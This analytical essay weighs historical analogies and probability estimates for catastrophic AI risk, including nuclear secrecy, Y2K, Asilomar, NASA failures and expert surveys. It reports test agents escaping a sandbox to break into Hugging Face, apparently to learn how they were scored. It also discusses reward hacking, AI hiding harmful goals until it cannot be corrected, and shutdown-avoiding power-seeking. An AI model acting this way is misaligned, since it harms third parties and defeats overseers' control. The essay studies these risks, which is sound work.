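Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons say the technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms made from scarce materials, whereas AI is software used across the economy and developed mostly by private companies. Hatz accepts the differences but finds that authors use the comparison in three ways that don't require close similarity. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, which help them say exactly where competition over AI differs. They cite the radical plans of the 1940s to show that governments have taken such ideas seriously before. They also use the comparison to identify policies that won't work. Many proposals would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but most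 analyses of the idea stress its limits. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and uranium is much easier to track than software.

Hatz has described how people use the analogy but has not shown that their lessons are right. By requiring recommendations, she probably also left out researchers who studied the nuclear record and decided it had nothing to offer. Her point about policies that won't work is still good, because a difference between the technologies can strengthen that kind of lesson. For example, if inspectors struggle to track a metal they can weigh, they will have more trouble tracking a file that anyone can copy.

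### Szilard and secrecy

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Each atom that split would release neutrons that split more atoms, which could make a bomb possible. The historian Spencer Weart writes that for more than five years Szilard alone concentrated on the problems of nuclear energy and secrecy. He assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938, Otto Hahn discovered in Germany that uranium atoms split. After the news got out, three other physicists saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Szilard persuaded one of them, Enrico Fermi, to keep quiet. Another, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, published his results in March and April 1939, and by the end of April the German war office had a secret nuclear project.

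Szilard had more success later, when Fermi agreed not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. The Germans had measured graphite inaccurately and relied on heavy water, a scarcer material whose supply the Allies sabotaged. Yet Soviet scientists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans don't appear to have noticed. MIRI concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much, since the project was far behind for other reasons.

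The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, had military security and still leaked. By one Soviet estimate, spies obtained 10,000 typed pages, and historians often credit them with saving the Soviet bomb programme one to two years. Some of the secrecy also gave information away. Soviet scientists guessed that a bomb project was under way when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. After the war they compared two editions of an official American report, noticed that the second omitted a sentence about a reactor problem, and realised that the problem was important.

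Ord uses the leaks from the American and British atomic bomb programmes to argue that AI safety research has to happen alongside the rest of AI development. Some people have proposed building more powerful AI first and working out how to control it shortly before it reaches general intelligence. But if ideas leak within two months to two years, as they did from those programmes, rivals would be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time for safety work. Ord admits that only the Soviets spied so well and that they may have had unusual advantages, such as recruits who believed in communism and thought they were helping a wartime ally. However, a company in peacetime would find it harder to keep secrets than an army laboratory in the desert did, which supports his conclusion.

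Other writers take different lessons from the same events. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy can damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs. A report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argues that Szilard and his colleagues failed to influence how governments used the bomb because they weren't the decision-makers. Langosco (2022), reviewing that report in *Linkpost*, accepts the weaker claim that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with. A funder could accept all these lessons and still have to choose between funding safety research, diplomacy, or training for scientists in how governments work.

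### The Baruch Plan

After the Second World War, the United States briefly offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how an International Atomic Development Authority would have controlled atomic energy, managed nuclear materials and carried out inspections. The plan would have barred countries from doing dangerous nuclear work of their own. Within days, the Soviet Union proposed a rival plan that would have banned the weapons first. Serious negotiation was over by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

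Writers on AI disagree about why the plan failed, and their explanations lead to different advice. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is among Hatz's 43, think it failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. They advise against any AI agreement that would preserve one country's lead. *Cold War to Code War*, by the AI risk campaign group ControlAI, blames states' reluctance to give up sovereignty and recommends agreements that make giving it up politically easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a single monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement of the kind that the IAEA, a much weaker body, has carried out since 1957.

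Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American administration had itself lost hope in the plan. If they are right, a fairer or less intrusive plan would probably have failed as well. We can't tell from 1946 whether such a plan would succeed between governments that got on better. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the outcome as a single observation and advise readers to learn mainly from how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions.

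Some differences between 1946 and today make an international agreement harder to reach, while others make it easier. By 1946 the world had seen the destruction of Hiroshima, and AI has caused no comparable disaster. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow had, and had less reason to treat every gain by a rival as a loss. Some researchers have revived the plan. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It still considers an international monopoly on advanced AI, because the alternatives have serious weaknesses too.

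### Electricity, panics and the millennium bug

People who doubt the extinction warnings also cite past technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will change the world about as gradually as earlier inventions did. They still allow for large effects, since they count electricity and the internet as "normal" too. Their best example is the electric factory. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line instead of just replacing steam engines with electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because organisations have to change how they work before they can rely on it. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects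 the transformative effects to take "decades" and judges that on catastrophic risks "we have work to do but we're on track".

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* suggests one possible difference. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that needed brains, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced brains as well. Factories' slow adoption of electric motors is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform most workplaces overnight. It has little bearing on accidents inside an AI company, where a system can escape control and do damage before it has any customers. OpenAI, for example, was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

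The panics that GZERO Media lists are weaker evidence. Scribes smashed printing presses because they feared for their jobs, newspapers worried that radio would keep children up listening to jazz, and people thought television would rot the brain. None of these alarms was about mass death, and the scribes were right that printing threatened their trade. The sample is also biased, because people call an alarm a panic once it looks foolish, so such lists never include early warnings that proved right, like those about asbestos. Despite these past panics, the GZERO Media column proposes an independent international body for AI, modelled on a central bank.

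A more recent example is the Year 2000 problem, or millennium bug. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, and engineers feared the programs would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and little went wrong. One of the worse failures was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Some people concluded that the danger had been a myth, while many of the engineers believed they had prevented a disaster.

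The quiet New Year of 2000 was very weak evidence about whether the Y2K danger had been real. The more effective people believe a precaution to be, the less they can learn from the absence of a disaster. Suppose someone in 1999 thought there was a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would cause a disaster, and a 90% chance that the repairs would prevent it. A quiet night was then 90% likely if the danger was real and certain if it wasn't, so seeing one should lower this person's probability that the danger was real only from 50% to about 47% (0.45 divided by 0.95). If nobody had repaired anything, the same quiet night would have proved that the danger wasn't real.

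Comparing places that spent different amounts on Y2K repairs helps show how much of that work was needed. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries and small businesses that had done little also had few serious failures, which suggests that much of the money was wasted. But many of them relied less on old software, and some received programs that suppliers had already corrected for larger customers. His comparison is better evidence that governments overspent than that there was nothing to repair.

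### Asilomar

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They feared that modified bacteria might escape and spread disease. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. Some experiments would need weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, and the epidemics that the biologists had feared never occurred.

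Berg considered the conference a success because scientists had raised the alarm themselves, before anyone was hurt, and had earned the public's trust. AI researchers had this example in mind when they met at the same place in 2017 to agree on principles for safe AI. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 request but came to think the fears were groundless and campaigned against the rules. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), criticised the organisers for keeping biological weapons and the ethics of genetic engineering off the agenda. She argued that treating the matter as a technical question of laboratory safety helped scientists keep control of their research.

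Berg's and Watson's readings are both possible partly because the lack of an epidemic is as ambiguous as the quiet New Year. But here there is later evidence. Biologists worked under looser rules for decades without the harm they had feared, so the early estimates of the danger were probably too high for most experiments. The pause was still reasonable, because it lasted only about seven months, affected only a few kinds of experiment, and gave biologists time to think about a danger nobody could yet measure.

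A pause on AI would be harder to arrange because companies already dominate the field. Berg wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists need to involve the public early, and that it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. Wright's criticism may apply to AI more easily, since an industry that writes its own safety rules also decides which dangers they cover.

### Learning without survivors

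Bostrom and Ord start from a more basic objection, which is that trial and error requires survivors and extinction would leave none. Makrehchi is reassured that every past upheaval, including the Black Death and the arrival of nuclear weapons, eventually became governable. But if one of them had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, which is one reason base rates for extinction are hard to interpret.

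The atomic scientists faced this problem in the summer of 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea and set the whole world on fire. They couldn't test this safely, so they did further calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that it was impossible. They were right, but Ord points out that wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review and that the scientists had a motive to reach that answer. American physicists later spent much longer on a calculation for the 1954 Castle Bravo test and still made a serious mistake. They assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add nothing to the explosion, but it contributed more energy than the form they were counting on, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. Physicists could learn from Castle Bravo and used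 that form of lithium in later bombs, whereas a similar mistake in 1942 might have left nobody to correct it.

Past failures may still offer lessons about a new kind of disaster, because the organisations that cause it may behave in familiar ways. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, accepts that we can't learn about novel risks by trial and error, but thinks some rules from experience still apply. He says decision-makers should listen to experts, expect to dislike what they hear, and remember that people with interests at stake may attack the experts. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, had warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, then overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected.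 NASA's management claimed to aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about one in 68.

The loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 supports the idea that institutions repeat their mistakes. Insulating foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. When foam hit *Columbia*'s wing during launch, engineers asked for images of the damage and managers refused. The investigators compared NASA's behaviour to how it had acted before the loss of *Challenger*. The cause of the damage was different, but NASA had again taken past survival as evidence of safety. If an agency with public inquiries and an exhaustive record of its first disaster could repeat this mistake, an AI company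 under commercial pressure could too.

Price limits the comparison between the Thiokol engineers and AI experts. The engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and NASA had procedures for hearing them, even if it used them badly. AI experts disagree about machines that have not been built, and in 2023 Price saw no institution with the authority to judge between them.

Small failures often come before large ones, and the attack on Hugging Face could be an early sign of worse. But small failures serve as warnings only if they have the same cause as the large one and people can see them. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI with harmful goals might behave well while it was weak, to avoid being corrected, and act on those goals only once nobody could stop it. In that case, good behaviour during testing would be poor evidence of safety. A funder can use NASA's history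 to judge whether managers are likely to act on a warning, but needs research on AI systems themselves to judge whether a dangerous AI would give one.

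## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe without precedent

To apply the expected-loss rule to loss of control, a funder needs a probability, but there are no past cases to count. People who estimate it draw on the record of related disasters, arguments about how capable AI would behave, surveys of experts, or early incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### What a clean record rules out

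People have had nuclear weapons since 1945, and no technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity. Statisticians have a shortcut, the *rule of three*, for working out how much such a record proves. If a disaster has the same probability p every year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that still fits the record at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

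(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For the 81 years since 1945, the limit is 3/81, or about 3.7% a year.

That is a very loose limit. A risk of 3.7% a year would make a catastrophe about 98% likely within a century, and 81 quiet years can't exclude it. They can't exclude a risk of zero either. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which nobody believes of nuclear weapons and which makes even less sense for a technology that is changing as fast as AI. If we count only the four years or so since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the record excludes nothing below about 53% a year. (The shortcut breaks down for so few years, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

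A longer record gives a tighter limit. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the 200,000 years for which *Homo sapiens* has existed to bound the risk of extinction from natural causes. Applying the rule of three to that span gives a risk of at most one in 67,000 a year, but this limit covers only dangers that were present throughout, such as supervolcanoes. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids more directly, by finding them and calculating their paths. Broad and Metz report that NASA puts the risk this century of an impact that would endanger human existence at essentially zero. Future AI systems can't be observed in this way because they don't exist yet.

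Even the loose limits may be too reassuring, because only survivors can compile a record. Imagine 1,000 civilisations like ours, each with a 3.7% chance of extinction every year. After 81 years about 47 would be left, and historians in all 47 would report no extinction, just as they would if the risk had been zero. Survivors' records therefore understate the risk of anything that leaves no survivors, an effect that Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. The bias is much weaker for smaller disasters. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive to record it, so the years since 1945 without one are better evidence about the risk of such a war than about the risk of extinction.

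Philosophers disagree about how much humanity's survival reveals about past risk, since no one would be alive to observe the alternative. John Leslie imagined a prisoner whose firing squad of fifty marksmen all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but his survival is still a good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. If humanity is like the prisoner, its survival is at least some evidence that the risk was low. Whichever side is right, the historical record leaves a range of probabilities far too wide to help decide how to divide a budget. Most people who assign a high probability to losing control of AI base it on theory.

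### The argument that capable AI would seek power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the theory its most careful form in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act on plans of their own (65%).
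2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps multiply to about 5%, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The method makes it easy to see where two people disagree, but the product is sensitive to small changes. Few people could credibly claim to know such probabilities to within ten percentage points, yet adding ten points to each of the first five steps gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives 1.8%.

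Steps 3 and 4 depend on an idea called *instrumental convergence*. Bostrom argued in 2012 that some things, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals would probably all pursue them. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes would both do better if they had more computers and nobody could switch them off.

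The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this argument moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many kinds of intelligent agent would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad calls this "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and argues that its leading defences fail.

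One defence rests on cases in which training went wrong. Researchers rewarded a simple agent for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, meant to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will have somewhat wrong goals. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow humanity. He also thinks the examples come from systems too simple to understand what people wanted. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, and it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives.

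The other defence is a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or go on to settle in any of three other states. If we assign four different rewards to these four outcomes in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the assignments. In the other three-quarters, a patient agent would avoid shutting down. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

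Thorstad replies that keeping options open isn't the same as disempowering people, and that an agent might even lose options by disempowering them, since it would have fewer others to deal with. He also imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has more states than the room, the same theorem implies that most agents would go there. Then either engineers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or counting outcomes is a bad way to predict behaviour. His deeper objection is that training doesn't shuffle rewards at random. There are more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her across, but that doesn't make a decently brought-up person likely to rob her.

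His critique of the theorem seems right to me only if we take it to show that the proof is missing, which is mostly how he takes it.

The lack of proof that a catastrophe will happen is not evidence that the danger is small, and a funder needs only a probability to make a decision. GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence of how it would behave, because a system that can explain why an action is wrong may still take it.

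The best reply comes from *AI Survival Stories*, in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that people and AI systems could come into conflict even if the AI systems don't have monstrous values. Both may want the same scarce resources, and people plan to keep control of AI systems whose goals would be easier to achieve without that control. They also argue that the danger doesn't require superintelligence, since millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities might end up running much of the economy and many weapons.

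They also ask the optimist to explain how humanity survives, and find four main ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of four probabilities of failure, each assuming that the earlier safeguards have failed. If each probability is 50%, the product is about 6%. To reach Ng's one in 10 million, a person would need to be more than 98% sure that each safeguard would work, including the last one after the other three had failed.

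Cappelen and colleagues conclude that ruling out a significant risk takes unreasonable confidence, but that depends on what counts as significant. Someone who is 82% sure of each safeguard arrives at a risk of about 0.1%, and being 82% sure isn't outlandish. They also look ahead a few thousand years and count near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their figure should be higher than one for extinction this century. Their argument makes a probability as low as Ng's hard to defend, but it is consistent with anything from a fraction of a percent to well over half.

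### What experts say when asked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is the broadest recent survey of judgement about AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks in which they claimed expertise, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

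The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are. "Dangerous capabilities", a category that includes AI systems able to deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. When the experts assumed that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, that estimate fell to 12%. Four other risks stayed above 10%: weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The estimate for misaligned AI fell by eight percentage points to 9%.

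These numbers are very weak evidence about extinction. A catastrophe in this study means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation. Extinction would kill about 8,200 times as many people as the threshold for deaths, and the financial threshold doesn't require any deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that in a year. They admit that the different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They also warn against adding the risks together, since one disaster could fall into several categories.

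The threshold matters because the same people give very different probabilities for disasters of different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

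The institute had run a larger exercise in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophe, with incentives for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They forecast alone, then debated within their own group, and then debated with the other group before forecasting again. The groups still disagreed at the end, when the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

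One way to choose between the two is to check which has been more accurate so far. By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. But the experts were further off on the price of green hydrogen, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Forecasters who did well on short-term questions did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than the others.

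A funder therefore can't use the check to choose between 3% and 0.38%. But it gives some reason to think the 2022 figures are too low, if faster progress makes catastrophe more likely, as the 2026 panel believes. The panel's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has a much larger sample but asks for a quick judgement instead of a long debate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. The group ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to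 Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. About a quarter of the respondents gave at least 25%.

| Who answered | Event | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts questioned by Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities (over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar) | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| 2026 panel, experts | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
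| 2026 panel, experts | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% or 10%, depending on progress (median) |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 10% (median) |

A funder who thinks each AI researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean of their answers, because the expected loss depends on the average probability. In the AI Impacts survey, using the mean instead of the median nearly doubles the figure. But the mean gives a lot of weight to a minority with very high estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers to the 2023 question ranged from 0% to 100%. The paper put the same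 question to 241 language models. Their agreement with the researchers' latest median isn't independent support for it, since the models learned from text that people wrote about the same debate.

The estimates also depend on who answers. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied to the latest survey, and Grace's group thinks the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a nearly identical question. People worried enough to attend such an event are likely to give high answers. The Delphi study has a milder form of this problem, because some of its experts nominated themselves.

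Survey estimates can depend as much on how a question is worded as on who answers it. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the same chance on the automation of every occupation only by 2098. Since their answers differ by 56 years for two milestones in their own field that sound almost the same, their estimates of extinction risk deserve wide margins of error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI, so nobody can tell whose probabilities to trust.

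Individual estimates from inside the companies are even harder to compare. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% but gives no date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neither figure is directly comparable to Hubinger's 10% for the next decade.

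### The attack on Hugging Face

Theorists and forecasters can check their ideas against the incident that Coxon called a warning shot. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

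OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also reports.

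A sceptical November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal attributes the agents' behaviour to their training and the test conditions. During training, the agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating without being caught, so they learned to cheat and hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured environment, with the safeguards of its commercial products switched off. The essay compares such tests to test flights in which engineers push prototype aircraft to extremes to find out what breaks. It reports no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards.

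The attack is less mysterious given this explanation, but it is still worrying. Hugging Face was a real company, not part of the test. The agents' behaviour also resembles the tomato example, in which a system pursues its reward in a way that nobody intended. But these agents were among the most capable language models in the world, which counts against Thorstad's suggestion that such failures occur mostly in simple systems. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover its own role, which is a poor sign for any plan that relies on people noticing trouble and stepping in.

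The attack is much weaker evidence for the later steps of Carlsmith's argument. The agents were trying to get a better score, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they were seeking lasting power over people. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it could contain them. Keeping control of the world against human resistance would take far more ability than breaking into a company, and we can't tell from the attack whether future systems will have that ability.

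How much the incident should change anyone's estimate depends on how much more likely it was in a world heading for a loss of control than in a safe one. Suppose a funder had put the chance of an eventual loss of control at 1%. If such an attack was five times as likely in the first world, the funder should now say about 4.8%. If it was only 1.2 times as likely, because rewarding cheating and leaving access open would produce such an attack in either world, the estimate rises only to 1.2%. The two camps disagree about this ratio, so the same attack can confirm the fears of one and leave the other unimpressed. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and knew the early existential-risk community at Oxford, told Broad and Metz that too many people who think about the subject today "interpret all events in light of this story". The same criticism could apply to sceptics who have a ready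 explanation for every incident.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all of these estimates. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. Estimates of extinction risk from AI have no suitable reference class, and no theory is precise enough to replace one. The estimates therefore rest on subjective judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to very rare events.

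A forecaster's scores are weak evidence of whether their very small probabilities are accurate. Under one common scoring rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 0 if the event doesn't happen. In that case, the penalty is 0.0001 for a forecast of 1% and practically zero for a forecast of one in a million. Telling the two forecasters apart by their scores would take an enormous number of questions, yet the first forecast implies an expected loss from the catastrophe 10,000 times as large.

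In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that predictions of human extinction can't be proved wrong. She says scientific claims have to be falsifiable to avoid resembling religious arguments. The same report quotes Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, who says a virus that could wipe out humanity would be hard to make because a mistake at any one of many steps would ruin it. Khlaaf is right that nobody could confirm a prediction of extinction afterwards, but researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether AI systems resist being switched off. Xing's objection also addresses one part of the argument, the difficulty of making such a virus.

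Breakthrough Journal's essay objects instead to the use of seemingly precise probabilities in place of a close look at how a disaster would happen. It criticises a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that tried to rule out ways in which AI might cause extinction. RAND excluded nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, but thought that AI might secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gases to do it. The essay questions why an AI could commandeer factories to make gases but not warheads. It also argues that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that left survivors would still be unthinkable. The writers have spent much of their careers disputing environmental alarms and claim no special knowledge of AI, but their advice to examine how a disaster would happen as well as its probability is sound, and Carlsmith's six steps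 are an attempt to do both.

The main reply to all these critics is that refusing to state a probability doesn't remove it from the decision. In the two-programme example, a funder who chose B over A would be acting as if extinction were less likely than about 0.06%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the danger that it makes biological catastrophes easier to cause, which required an estimate of that danger. It uses the tournament's forecasts as the best available, but acknowledges that they might be wrong.

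This reply works better for a foundation than for a government. A foundation that spends its own money on the basis of a doubtful estimate wastes that money if the estimate is wrong, whereas a government that bans a technology on the same basis harms people who may have had good reasons to reject the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against such restrictions and much weaker against research grants. The reply also doesn't show that a stated probability is more accurate than an unstated one, only that other people can challenge it.

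A funder may also be able to choose a programme without settling which forecast is right. The superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI experts' 3% and the AI Impacts median of 10% are all well above the break-even probability of 0.06%, so programme A is the better choice under all three. This assumes that A removes 0.1% of the extinction risk. If it removed only 0.006%, the break-even probability would rise to about 1%, between the superforecasters' estimate and the AI experts', and the funder's choice would depend on which forecast they trusted.

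## How much weight to give future generations

The break-even probabilities so far count only the 8.2 billion people now alive, but extinction would also prevent all future lives. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he saw a far greater difference between the two wars, because only the second would end human history, and Earth might stay habitable for another billion years.

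*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quantifies Parfit's point. If a billion people can live on Earth at once for a billion years, and each lives about a century, the future holds 10¹⁶ lives (ten million billion). Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom proposed *maxipok*, a rule of thumb that anyone acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Ord argues similarly in *The Precipice* and estimates the total existential risk by 2100 at one in six.

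*Longtermism*, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define it in *Essays on Longtermism*, is roughly the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the stronger claim that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. They compare extinction prevention with bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Their estimates of how many lives $100 would save in other ways depend on how many people they expect to live in the future:

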